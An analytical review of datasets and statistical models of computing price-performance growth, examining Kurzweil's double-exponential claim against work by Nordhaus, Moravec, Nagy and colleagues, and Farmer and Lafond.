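In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom fitted exponential curves to McCallum's data on computer prices and performance. AI Impacts summarises the results:

| Measure | Time for a tenfold gain | 95% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS per dollar | 5.6 years | 5.3–5.9 years | 1.7 years |
| FLOPS per dollar | 7.7 years | 6.5–9.2 years | 2.3 years |

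The choice of measure matters for forecasts, because a thousandfold improvement takes about 17 years at the first rate and 23 at the second. The intervals understate the real uncertainty because they assume one constant growth rate for the whole period.

The growth rate changed over time. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted MIPS per dollar over 20-year stretches, the estimates fell into two or three clusters, with tenfold gains taking about 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years, or doubling times of 1.3, 2.6 and 1.1 years. The slump of the 1970s and 1980s and the later recovery resemble what Nordhaus found, and the doubling time during the slump is similar to his.

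They suggested that the slump might reflect the spread of cheap home computers with weak processors. They also grouped machines by price and found that the cheapest class improved fastest, with a tenfold gain every 4.3 years, compared with every 7.1 years for the class that improved slowest.

### Which datasets share sources

The long-run estimates agree closely. AI Impacts estimates that computing per dollar has grown tenfold roughly every 5 years since the 1940s in Nordhaus's data, every 5 years in Muehlhauser and Rieber's, and every 5.6 years in Sandberg and Bostrom's. But the estimates are not all independent. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's dataset, most of which came from Moravec.

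| Dataset | Main sources |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Moravec, among others |
| Nordhaus, July 2001 | Moravec and Kurzweil, partly checked against technical reports |
| Nordhaus, March 2002 | Moravec's original ratings for 89 of 187 devices, McCallum's for 19 |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | Army surveys, Knight and McCallum, with new research on early machines |
| Koh and Magee | Mostly Moravec |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Koh and Magee |
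| Sandberg and Bostrom | McCallum |

In the July 2001 draft, Nordhaus averaged his sources where they disagreed. Averaging Moravec with Kurzweil adds less independent evidence than it seems to, since Kurzweil used Moravec's data. Neither man had explained how he rated the earliest machines, and Nordhaus got no useful answer when he asked.

The 2002 draft overlaps heavily with Moravec's data in the years that matter most for recent acceleration. Of its 48 machines from 1990 to 1997, 38 have Moravec's original ratings, so the fast growth it shows in the 1990s rests largely on the same evidence as his. McCallum's data give better support because they show a similar recovery and do not appear to come from Moravec. However, they are not an independent check on Nordhaus's 2007 paper, which relies on them for computers up to 2003. AI Impacts suspects that even the seemingly separate datasets drew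 on similar original sources.

For the years before 1940, AI Impacts compares only Nordhaus's 2001 data with Muehlhauser and Rieber's. Although both derive from Moravec, computing per dollar grew tenfold about every 20 years in Muehlhauser and Rieber's series and declined slightly in Nordhaus's. The best independent evidence for a break in the 1940s is the small set of early machines that Nordhaus and Weese researched from historical sources. These machines leave the exact pre-war growth rate uncertain, but even growing tenfold every 20 years means doubling every six years, about four times the average post-war doubling time.

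## Kurzweil's double exponential in calculations per second per $1,000

Kurzweil saw a smooth curve where Nordhaus found breaks and a slump, although some of their data came from the same source. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil reported that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and that by 2001 it was doubling every year. He concluded that computing had followed a double exponential. He used this curve to make forecasts for specific years in the essay and in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

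Kurzweil's curve covers five technologies, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, applies only to integrated circuits. Kurzweil preferred to track speed per dollar because it also reflects improvements in computer design, such as carrying out several instructions in parallel.

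### The fitted formula

Kurzweil fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40 / 6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

Kurzweil's double exponential gives one calculation every 28 hours per $1,000 in 1900 and 2.5 billion a second in 2000, a gain of about 48 doublings. The doubling time at a given moment falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, halving every 57 years.

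The formula gives average doubling times of 2.8 years for 1910–1950 and 2.0 years for 1950–1966, close to those in the essay. But Kurzweil did not always use the three-year figure for the same period. Elsewhere in the essay he dates it loosely to "early in the twentieth century", and in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) he dates it to the beginning of the century, when his formula gives about four years.

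Taken literally, doubling times of three years in 1900, two in 1950 and one in 2000 imply hyperbolic growth, with the doubling time reaching zero in 2050. Under double exponential growth, the doubling time would fall from 3 years to 1.7 to 1 over the same dates. Both patterns fit figures rounded to whole years.

### Why growth was supposed to speed up

Kurzweil's explanation has two feedback loops. People use each generation of technology to build the next, as when engineers design new computers on existing ones. Better technology also attracts more money, which pays for further improvement.

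In the appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he put both loops into equations. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The first loop is

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Better tools therefore produce a constant growth rate in this model, and acceleration has to come from the second loop. Kurzweil added the resources spent on computing, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially:

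N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV.

The growth rate of both W and V is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises by the same proportion every year. That is a double exponential.

The 2001 essay makes the same argument but gets the algebra wrong. Its final formula is V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), which Kurzweil calls a double exponential. But the two exponents multiply, so the formula simplifies to Ca times a constant raised to the power t², and its growth rate rises linearly. Kurzweil corrected the mistake in the 2005 version.

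A larger problem is that the model does not fit plausible spending figures. In Kurzweil's fitted formula the growth rate rises by 1.2% a year, so N would also have to grow by 1.2% a year. He put total spending on computing at about $1 trillion a year in 2005. At that growth rate, spending would have been about $290 billion in 1905, decades before the first electronic computer.

Actual spending grew much faster. The 2005 book reports that semiconductor revenue, a rough proxy for spending, grew 18% a year from 1958 to 2002. If N had grown at that rate, a two-year doubling time would have fallen to half a day by 2002 under the model. The model could still work if extra money had sharply diminishing returns, so that doubling the budget raised the growth rate by only about 5%. But Kurzweil gives no independent evidence for such a figure, and choosing it to match the bend would not explain why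 the curve bends.

He also suggested that networks could produce a double exponential. If a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size, knowledge could grow in proportion to W·ln W as well as W. This explanation avoids the spending problem, but he did not estimate the size of the effect.

### Joining the S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology can grow exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. By the time one technology nears its limit, another is usually established in a niche. Engineers spent the 1950s shrinking vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller. By about 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios, and they went on to replace tubes in computers.

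On a log axis, these overlapping S-curves can join into one long rising line, but the line need not bend upwards. If each technology improved computing a thousandfold over 20 years and then gave way to the next, the result would be roughly a straight line with a doubling time of two years, however many technologies followed. An upward bend requires each S-curve to be steeper than the last. Kurzweil says in the book that they are. The handover from one technology to another explains how growth could continue past the limits of a single technology, but not why each curve would be steeper.

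### The 49 machines

Kurzweil describes the machines on his chart as 49 "famous" calculators and computers, so they are neither a random sample nor a series of record-setting machines. His examples range from the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census to the personal computer on which he dictated the essay. As in Moravec's data, part of the rise may reflect a shift towards cheap mass-market machines.

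The source list for the chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, has 16 entries, including computer-history websites, magazines and a 1961 report on the US Army's computers. Two are by Moravec: his file of processor data and his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Kurzweil did not say which sources he used for which machines, so readers cannot tell how many of the 49 ratings came from Moravec. The source list for the chart that extends the curve through the twenty-first century, *Exponential Growth of Computing*, has the same 16 entries.

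The book presents Moravec's chart as a similar result from a different but overlapping set of computers. Because the two sets share some computers, the charts' agreement is not independent support.

The next table compares the average doubling times from Kurzweil's formula with those of the best machines in Moravec's table. It shows where the formula's smooth curve departs from closely related data, but it does not test the formula against Kurzweil's own 49 machines.

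| Period | Kurzweil's formula | Best machines in Moravec's table |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1939 | 3.2 years | 6.8 years |
| 1939–1949 | 2.4 years | 1.0 years |
| 1949–1969 | 2.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 1969–1990 | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 1990–1997 | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |

Kurzweil's formula and Moravec's best machines agree well for 1949–1969 and for the 1990s. They differ most before 1950. From 1900 to 1939 the formula rises about 4,700-fold, while the machines improved 53-fold. In the next decade the formula rises 18-fold, while the machines improved 1,190-fold. The formula thus shows gradual acceleration over half a century instead of the sudden jump of the 1940s. Its doubling time also shrinks steadily between 1949 and 1990, but the machines' doubling time was about the same in both halves of that period.

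Two of Kurzweil's statements also fit poorly with yearly doubling. In 2001 he wrote that the industry was adding one MIPS per $1,000 every day, and in the 2005 book that it was adding one every five hours. That rate rose 4.8-fold in about four years, or doubled every 1.8 years, whereas yearly doubling would have raised it 16-fold. However, the figures are round, and an error of a factor of two could bring the doubling time down to 1.2 years.

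Kurzweil's later book *How to Create a Mind* (2012) includes a version of the chart that runs to 2010. Muehlhauser and Rieber could not find the chart's data sources or determine whether he had adjusted the prices for inflation, so they used Koh and Magee's dataset instead.

### Tuomi's objections to the chart

In *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003), the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed the price Kurzweil had used in the chart for the IBM 7090, a transistor mainframe from 1959, and objected that Kurzweil had placed Babbage's Analytical Engine at 1900. He also argued that the semiconductor industry showed no sign of the accelerating resources that Kurzweil's theory required.

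The price of the IBM 7090 affects only one of the 49 points. Even a tenfold error would move that point by only one order of magnitude on a chart that covers more than 14. The machine also dates from the middle of the period, where a single point has little influence on the overall bend. Such an error could matter more in a growth rate calculated over a short period that starts or ends with the 7090, because a factor of ten equals more than three doublings.

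Babbage's engine has more influence because it is at the left-hand end of the chart. It is also a poor data point, since it was never built and so has no market price or measured speed. Babbage designed it in the 1830s, so Kurzweil's and Moravec's dates are both wrong. Correcting the date would make the later acceleration look greater, because the same early progress would be spread over a much longer time and the early part of the curve would be flatter.

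Tuomi's objection about resources concerns Kurzweil's explanation rather than his data. It overstates what the model requires, because resources (N) only have to grow exponentially, at a constant rate. Faster growth in N would make computing accelerate even more than a double exponential. But Tuomi was right to look at resources, since they are the only source of acceleration in Kurzweil's main model. If the link between spending and growth is weak, computing per dollar may still have accelerated in the past, but there is less reason to expect the acceleration to continue.

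None of these objections removes the upward bend. The sparse pre-war data and the jump in the 1940s are more serious problems for Kurzweil, because they mean a single break in the trend could produce much of the same shape. Kurzweil kept the chart of 49 machines in his 2005 book.

### Two meanings of "exponential"

A year earlier, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi had written that "regular doubling means exponential growth" and examined whether the data showed regular doubling. By this standard, a quantity whose doubling time keeps changing is not growing exponentially, even if it grows a millionfold. Tuomi noted that people had stretched Moore's original observation about components on a chip into a claim that computing power at a fixed cost doubles every 18 months. He thought Moore's Law had become popular partly because people could reinterpret it and choose the data that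 supported it.

In his 2003 reply to Tuomi, which Muehlhauser and Rieber quote, Kurzweil compared a quarter-MIPS computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars, with a 1,000-MIPS computer he had recently bought for $2,000. He wrote that these computers could never have existed if Tuomi were right, and he accused Tuomi of trying to prove that the world of information technology was "flat (i.e., linear)".

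If the MIT machine cost $2 million, computing per dollar improved about four-millionfold in 36 years, without adjusting for inflation. That is 22 doublings, or one every 1.6 years on average. The comparison rules out linear growth, which Tuomi had not proposed, but it cannot show whether the doublings came at regular intervals, because two machines give only an average. Steady growth, continuous acceleration, and a slump followed by a recovery would all be consistent with these two data points.

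Kurzweil and Tuomi agreed on more than their exchange suggests. If Kurzweil's chart is right, computing followed a double exponential and did not double at regular intervals, so its growth was not exponential in Tuomi's strict sense. They disagreed over whether the doubling time had shrunk consistently enough to support a forecast.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay is inconsistent about whether computation grows exponentially or faster. He correctly defines exponential growth as multiplication by a constant factor in each unit of time, then says that technology shows "double" exponential growth. Later he calls the growth of computation "an ongoing exponential". In the mathematical part, he describes accelerating returns as "exponentially growing" and equates them with "a 'regular Moore's Law'", although his main claim is that growth has been faster than that.

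He treats miniaturisation similarly. In the essay he says that technology is shrinking at a double exponential rate, but he gives only one figure, a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension, and a single rate cannot show that the rate is rising. In the 2005 book he calls the same trend simply exponential and lowers the factor to about four. In *How to Create a Mind*, he wrote that measures of information technology follow "amazingly precise exponential trajectories".

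One of the essay's most striking predictions needs only ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and his total matches a sum in which each decade proceeds at the rate it reaches by its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

The doubling time in this sum stays at ten years. Kurzweil adds in brackets that the acceleration is itself growing exponentially, but he doesn't need this to reach his total.

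### What $1,000 would buy

Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing capacity to turn the curve into forecasts. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, his estimate for reproducing what each brain region does without simulating every neuron in detail. He multiplied the figure for one brain by 10 billion people to get the capacity of the human race.

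| Milestone | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2023 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2037 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2049 |
| All human brains for one cent | 2059 (2001 essay only) |

Halving the estimate of the brain's computing power barely changed the predicted dates, because a factor of two is only one doubling in calculations per second per $1,000. Hardware did not reach the first milestone by 2023, the predicted date.

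Kurzweil also gave other dates for it. In the main text of the 2005 book, he takes 2025 from the chart, then brings it forward to about 2020 because he thought specialised chips and idle computers on the internet could provide cheaper computing. He expected the software to take about another decade. That is close to his separate forecast, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that by 2029 an AI would be able to do everything a human can do.

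The 2001 projections also changed what counted as a calculation. Kurzweil said the figures from 2000 onwards assumed the simple operations used in neural networks, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations. He estimated that this difference was equivalent to about six years of progress. The fitted formula has no jump in 2000, so it is unclear where the factor of 100 enters the curve.

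Kurzweil's forecast for the 2020s depended much more on the doubling time in 2000 than on further acceleration. The table compares the double exponential with growth at two constant doubling times, all starting from the formula's value for 2000. The doubling times are 1.2 years, which is the formula's doubling time in 2000, and 1.6 years, which is close to Nordhaus's post-war average.

| Growth after 2000 | $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second in | Calculations per second for $1,000 in 2045 |
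|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's double exponential | 2023 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Constant doubling time of 1.2 years | 2026 | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Constant doubling time of 1.6 years | 2035 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |

If acceleration continues, the first milestone arrives only three years earlier than it would with a constant 1.2-year doubling time. By 2045, the two projections differ by a factor of about 5,000.

Acceleration also makes the forecasts seem less sensitive to errors in estimating the brain's computing needs. Kurzweil wrote in the book that if his estimate was a billion times too low, the Singularity, his name for the merger of human and machine intelligence, would come only about 21 years later. At a constant doubling time of 1.2 years, the delay would be 36 years.

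Kurzweil expected the Singularity in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his prediction that people would by then "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". His formula stays finite that year, with a doubling time of about eight months. At $1 trillion of spending a year, it gives new computing in 2045 equal to about 24 million times the capacity of the human race, and reaches a billion times in about 2049. To reach a billion by 2045, annual spending would have to grow by about 10% a year from $1 trillion in 2005. If the doubling time had stayed at 1.2 years after 2000, $1 trillion in 2045 would buy only about 5,000 times the capacity of the human race.

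## A statistical test on six series: Nagy and colleagues, 2011

Kurzweil's chart does not show whether a smooth curve fits the history of computing better than a straight line or a single break. Nagy and colleagues, most of them at the Santa Fe Institute, tested this in 2011. They also examined data storage and communication, where the evidence does not depend on Moravec.

### Koh and Magee's data

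The data came from Koh and Magee, who in 2006 divided information technology into three functions and measured each with and without its price:

| Function | Measure | Measure with price | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Information per unit of volume | Information per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic and optical disks |
| Communication | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second, per kilometre and dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
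| Computation | MIPS | MIPS per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers using vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

Prices are in 2004 dollars. Each series measures a function, like storing bits, so it can span several technologies, such as punch cards and optical disks. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century.

The two computing series draw mostly on Moravec's data, so only the four series on storage and communication are a separate check on his chart. The six series are not six independent tests, because each priced series covers the same technologies as its unpriced partner, and the arrival of electronics affected computing, storage and communication.

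Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series and concluded that growth had been roughly exponential. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, called such trends "noisy" exponentials and attributed them to much the same feedback as Kurzweil's first loop, in which engineers build on what they already have.

Magee (2010), in *Towards quantification of the Role of Materials Innovation in overall Technological Development*, still described improvement rates as relatively constant. He put the gain in MIPS per dollar from 1965 to 2005 at about a billionfold, which is 30 doublings, or one every 1.3 years. His comparison starts two decades after the jump of the 1940s, so a steady rate over those 40 years is compatible with acceleration over a longer period.

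### Testing for a bend

A straight-line regression assumes that the trend is straight on a log axis and that the errors, the gaps between the data and the line, are independent of one another. Nagy and colleagues found that neither assumption held for Koh and Magee's series, so they replaced both.

For the trend, they used a family of curves based on the Box–Cox transformation, a standard statistical tool:

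(y^λ − 1)/λ = α + βt.

Solving for y gives

y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ).

The shape parameter λ (lambda) determines the kind of growth. At λ = 1 the curve is a straight line on an ordinary axis. As λ approaches zero it becomes an exponential. Below zero it is a hyperbola, the same curve as C/(T − t)^p, with p = −1/λ. Testing whether growth was exponential therefore means testing whether λ is zero.

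The value of λ also shows how fast the doubling time changes:

1. Taking logarithms gives ln y = ln[1 + λ(α + βt)]/λ.
2. The slope of this curve is the growth rate, k = β/[1 + λ(α + βt)].
3. The doubling time is ln 2/k, or (ln 2/β)·[1 + λ(α + βt)].
4. When t increases by one year, the doubling time changes by λ ln 2, because β cancels.

λ can be very close to zero and still produce a singularity. Kurzweil's round figures for the doubling time are three years in 1900, two in 1950 and one in 2000. The doubling time falls by 0.02 years per year, so λ is −0.02/0.693, or about −0.029. These figures imply a singularity in 2050.

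The second change concerned the errors. If computers are better than the trend one year, they will probably still be better the next, since new designs build on old ones. Ordinary regression treats each such machine as fresh evidence and overstates how certain the trend is. Nagy and colleagues let the errors at two dates t and t′ be related, with a covariance of

σ²·e^(−|t − t′|/ρ),

where σ² is the variance of the errors and ρ sets how long they persist. If ρ were ten years, errors five years apart would have a correlation of 0.61, and errors 30 years apart one of only 0.05. This makes the test harder to pass. An upward bend means that the data lie above a straight line at both ends and below it in the middle, and a few long runs of good and bad luck could produce the same pattern.

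Even with this allowance, λ was significantly below zero in all six series. Doubling times shrank for storage and communication as well as computing, which is broader evidence of acceleration in the strong sense than any single chart of computers.

### Which accelerating curve?

A negative λ rules out a straight line but does not establish a hyperbola, because the Box–Cox family contains no other accelerating curve. Nagy and colleagues therefore also fitted a double exponential and a two-piece exponential, which has one constant growth rate before a break and another after it. They estimated the date of the break from the data.

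To compare the curves they used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = (number of parameters)·ln n − 2·ln L,

where n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the fitted curve makes the data. A lower score is better. The first term penalises flexibility, since a curve with more parameters can always bend closer to the points. With 30 points, for instance, one extra parameter has to make the data about 5.5 times as probable to earn its place.

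| Curve | Parameters | BIC result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | Rejected by separate tests |
| Hyperbola | 5 | Better than the double exponential in four series of six |
| Double exponential | 5 | Better than the hyperbola in two series of six |
| Two-piece exponential | 6 | Better than the hyperbola in every series except kilobits per second |

The two-piece exponential did best, but Nagy and colleagues judged the differences much too small to rank the three accelerating curves. A likelihood ratio test, which compares the likelihoods of two fits, favoured the two-piece exponential over the plain one in all six series. That test can be biased towards the two-piece curve, because searching for the best break date will usually improve the fit somewhat even if the data have no break.

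The worked example below shows why the accelerating curves are hard to separate. The entries are doublings since 1900. The first column is the hyperbola with doubling times of three, two and one years. The double exponential matches the hyperbola's level in 1900, 1950 and 2000, and the two-piece exponential matches it in 1900, 1963 and 2000.

| Year | Hyperbola | Double exponential | Two-piece exponential |
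|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1925 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| 1950 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 21.7 |
| 1975 | 34.7 | 35.3 | 36.2 |
| 2000 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| 2020 | 80.5 | 74.9 | 69.9 |
| 2040 | 135.4 | 99.7 | 84.9 |

Over a century in which the quantity grows by more than 16 orders of magnitude, the double exponential stays within a factor of two of the hyperbola, and the two-piece exponential stays within a factor of four. Ratings of early machines can be wrong by a factor of three, so these gaps are hard to detect. A single exponential through the same endpoints would be about 170 times too high in the late 1950s, which is much easier to detect. By 2040, the hyperbola is more than 50 billion times as high as the double exponential.

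The test therefore can't settle the disagreement between Nordhaus, who found a wartime break, and Kurzweil, who drew a smooth curve. Nagy and colleagues did not interpret their break dates as technological revolutions. They also expected the two-piece exponential to forecast badly, because if the growth rate has changed once, it may change again.

*What Next?* (1999), by the computer scientist Jim Gray, illustrates the problem. Gray saw three growth curves in computing per dollar, with doubling times of seven years before transistors, 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985 and one year after that. A two-piece curve can't represent all three periods. With three or more pieces, a series of breaks becomes hard to distinguish from a smooth acceleration.

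### A reason for the hyperbola, and its dates

Nagy and colleagues also offered a possible explanation for the hyperbolic form, in which an innovation needs many components and arrives only when the slowest is ready. If the components' completion times are roughly independent, the innovation's date usually follows one of three standard distributions for the largest of many random values.

Nagy and colleagues then linked that date to cost by assuming that the costs of independent technologies add up. The probabilities of completing those technologies by a given date multiply. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the cost must be proportional to −ln F(t), where F(t) is the probability that the innovation has arrived by time t. Performance is one divided by cost, so these steps together give exactly the Box–Cox curve.

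In this account, λ is negative if the innovation has a latest possible date, at which the cost would fall to zero. The other two distributions give exponential or slower growth. The argument therefore shows how a hyperbola could arise, but gives no reason to expect one in advance.

Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, argued that forecasters should treat hyperbolic growth as a warning that a trend cannot last. Their example was world population, which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted in 1960 with a hyperbola that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth departed from the hyperbola long before that date because fertility fell.

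For information technology, the fitted dates were too uncertain to mean much. Such dates can also shift as data accumulate. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) repeats an example of this from earlier work. Charlemagne, with data up to 800, would have forecast a singularity 300 years ahead, in about 1100. Napoleon, with more recent data, would have forecast one only 30 years ahead, in the first half of the nineteenth century. If the growth were truly hyperbolic, both forecasts would have given the same year, apart from noise.

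This suggests a way to distinguish the curves once more data exist. Dividing the doubling time by its yearly decline gives the number of years until it would reach zero at that rate. That number falls by one every year for a hyperbola but stays constant for a double exponential, because the doubling time and its decline shrink in proportion. With Kurzweil's formula, in which the doubling time halves every 57 years, the apparent singularity would always be about 82 years away.

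### What keeping only records does

Like Koh and Magee, Nagy and colleagues kept only record points, those that no earlier point had beaten. This helps because historians' lists of old machines are incomplete, and the best machines are the most likely to have been documented. A series of records also measures the same thing throughout, unlike Moravec's full table, where the mix of mainframes and home computers changes over time.

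But a record also depends on how many machines the compilers looked at. Suppose one standard deviation around the trend is a threefold difference. The best of ten machines will then beat a typical one by a factor of about five on average. If a dataset has one machine from an early period and ten from a later one, the larger sample alone will add more than two doublings to the progress shown by the records.

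Moravec's table has far more machines from around 1990 than from before 1940, so this bias probably bends the computing series upward somewhat. Two doublings are few compared with the roughly 41 in his data since 1900, but they would matter a great deal in an estimate for a single decade. The bias goes the other way at the start of a series, because the first point is always a record, however ordinary the machine, and early progress can therefore look too fast.

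Errors in the data distort a record series more than a full one. If the true doubling time is two years and someone overrates a machine by a factor of eight, that machine becomes a record that nothing beats for six years, until the trend has doubled three times. The chart shows a leap followed by a gap, which hides the real progress made in those years. Nagy and colleagues excluded one point, an Alpha Server from 2001, after Magee confirmed that its data were wrong. An error so near the end of a series is especially serious because the last few points strongly influence the estimated bend.

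A record series also can't fall, so if performance per dollar gets worse for a few years, the chart shows only a wider gap between points, as in charts of memory prices that keep only the lowest price so far. In the MIPS series, which ignores price, a laboratory can set a record by spending more on a bigger supercomputer, without any improvement in technology.

None of these effects seems large enough to produce the whole century-long bend, and they would have to occur in storage and communication too. But they weaken the comparison between accelerating curves, because those curves differ by about as much as the biases could shift the data.

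### How much of a bend can chance produce?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took a different view of departures from a trend. J. Doyne Farmer was also one of Nagy's co-authors. The model treats the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Here y_t is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ (mu) is the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock. Adding up the years gives

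y_t = y_0 + μt + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_t).

The sum in brackets distinguishes a random walk from an ordinary regression, in which one lucky year doesn't help predict the next. In a random walk the effect of a lucky year is permanent, so a breakthrough that cuts costs by an extra 20% leaves every later cost 20% lower than it would have been. These shocks accumulate, and the series can curve away from a straight line for decades even though μ never changes. Nagy and colleagues allowed errors to persist for a while, but in their model the data eventually return to the trend.

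Farmer and Lafond estimated the average change and the typical size of the shocks for each technology in their data, including three kinds of computer hardware:

| Technology | Years of data | Yearly fall in log cost | Standard deviation of shocks | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.4 years |
| DRAM, a computer's main memory | 37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1.5 years |
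| Hard disks | 20 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 1.2 years |

These figures let us estimate how much apparent acceleration chance would produce. If K is the standard deviation of the shocks, the difference between the average growth rates of two successive n-year periods has a standard deviation of K·√(2/n). For DRAM and 20-year periods, that is 0.12. About one time in six, chance alone would raise the average growth rate by at least 0.12 from one period to the next, for example from 0.39 to 0.51. The doubling time would appear to shrink from 1.8 years to 1.4, with no change in the underlying rate.

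Chance is a weaker explanation for changes over a century. The best machines in Moravec's table improved at a continuous rate of about 0.10 a year from 1900 to 1939 and 0.42 a year from 1939 to 1997. If shocks were as large as those for DRAM, this difference would be about four times what chance typically produces. Shocks twice as large would reduce that to about two times. Farmer and Lafond found that good years tend to follow good years, which makes long swings somewhat more likely. Even so, chance probably accounts for far less of the jump in the 1940s than of the smaller changes between later decades.

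Farmer and Lafond assumed a random walk and tested its forecasts. Most of their series were too short for the standard test of whether shocks are permanent. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) therefore overstate the result when they write that Farmer and Lafond rigorously showed long-term trends to be random walks around an exponential. Farmer and Lafond also cited Nordhaus, and Nagy and colleagues, as evidence of super-exponential improvement in computers, and suggested that Moore's Law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

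Farmer and Lafond's test was more demanding than Nagy's in one respect. They forecast costs from past dates as if the later costs were not yet known. They could make 6,391 such forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Nagy and colleagues fitted curves to data they already had, and they warned that such fits are unreliable guides to the future. In an example from Magee's 2008 slides, an S-curve fitted to Gordon Moore's original data on chip components levelled off below 10,000, but by 2008 the count had reached about a billion.

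The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than a fixed trend line. Each forecast re-estimated the drift from the five latest yearly changes, so the method adapts when the growth rate shifts, whether through a break or a smooth acceleration. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that growth rates stay constant for a century.

The model also shows how uncertain a forecast remains even if the underlying growth rate is constant. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error is

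K²·[(m − 1)/(m − 3)]·(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term from uncertainty about the average growth rate. With the DRAM figures and 36 yearly changes, a typical 20-year forecast is wrong by a factor of about nine, or about five years of progress at DRAM's average pace. This estimate assumes that the growth rate itself will not change.

### Extensions to later data

Koh and Magee's data end in the early 2000s, so the test covers the fast growth of the 1990s but little after that. Later extensions of the computing series have been informal. In 2014 Muehlhauser and Rieber added newer processors to Koh and Magee's figures for MIPS per dollar, using prices and speeds from hardware websites. They described the result as a continuing exponential trend, but didn't estimate λ or compare doubling times. AI Impacts later reported that links to Muehlhauser and Rieber's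 dataset appeared to be broken, which makes it harder for others to run the test on it.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that growth was still accelerating. It added one graphics card from 2023, the $270 AMD RX 7600, to Kurzweil's chart and fitted a double exponential by eye. The curve implied a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023. The author expected closer to a thousandfold improvement by 2030, but seven years at that doubling time would give about 180-fold, and the curve's further acceleration would add only a little. One reader asked how accurate the model's forecasts would have been in the past.

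Another reader, a former chip designer, applied a simple version of the doubling-time test to a list of computing prices on Wikipedia. Computing per dollar improved a hundredfold in the six years from 1997 to 2003. The next hundredfold improvement took nine years, to 2012, and the one after that took 11 years, ending with the RX 7600. The doubling times were therefore 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. The comparison rests on only four machines, but if it is right, doubling times began to lengthen at about the time Koh and Magee's data end.

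## Computing price-performance since 2005

The classic datasets end between 1997 and 2006, so nobody could have fitted their curves to later hardware. That makes later hardware a fair test of the claim that growth in computing per dollar was accelerating.

Kurzweil put the doubling time at about one year in the early 2000s, and in his fitted formula it halves every 57 years. If both held, the number of doublings from 2000 to 2025 would be

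(57 / ln 2) × (2^(25/57) − 1) ≈ 29.

| Assumption | Doublings, 2000–2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One year in 2000, then shrinking | 29 | 600 million |
| One year, constant | 25 | 34 million |
| Two years, constant | 12.5 | 5,800 |

Kurzweil's formula starts from a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2000, so it gives 24 doublings, close to the second row.

### Central processors

The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs most programs. Muehlhauser and Rieber thought in 2014 that their series of MIPS per dollar, which covers only CPUs in its later years, looked healthy. AI Impacts reads their chart as a tenfold gain every four years from 2000 to 2014, a doubling time of 1.2 years. But the series appears to decline sharply in its last few years, so this average does not describe the whole period.

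One cause of trouble was that clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, had stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Kurzweil's 2005 book still extended the clock-speed trend to 2016, using an industry roadmap from 2002. Muehlhauser and Rieber note that actual speeds fell far short of that projection.

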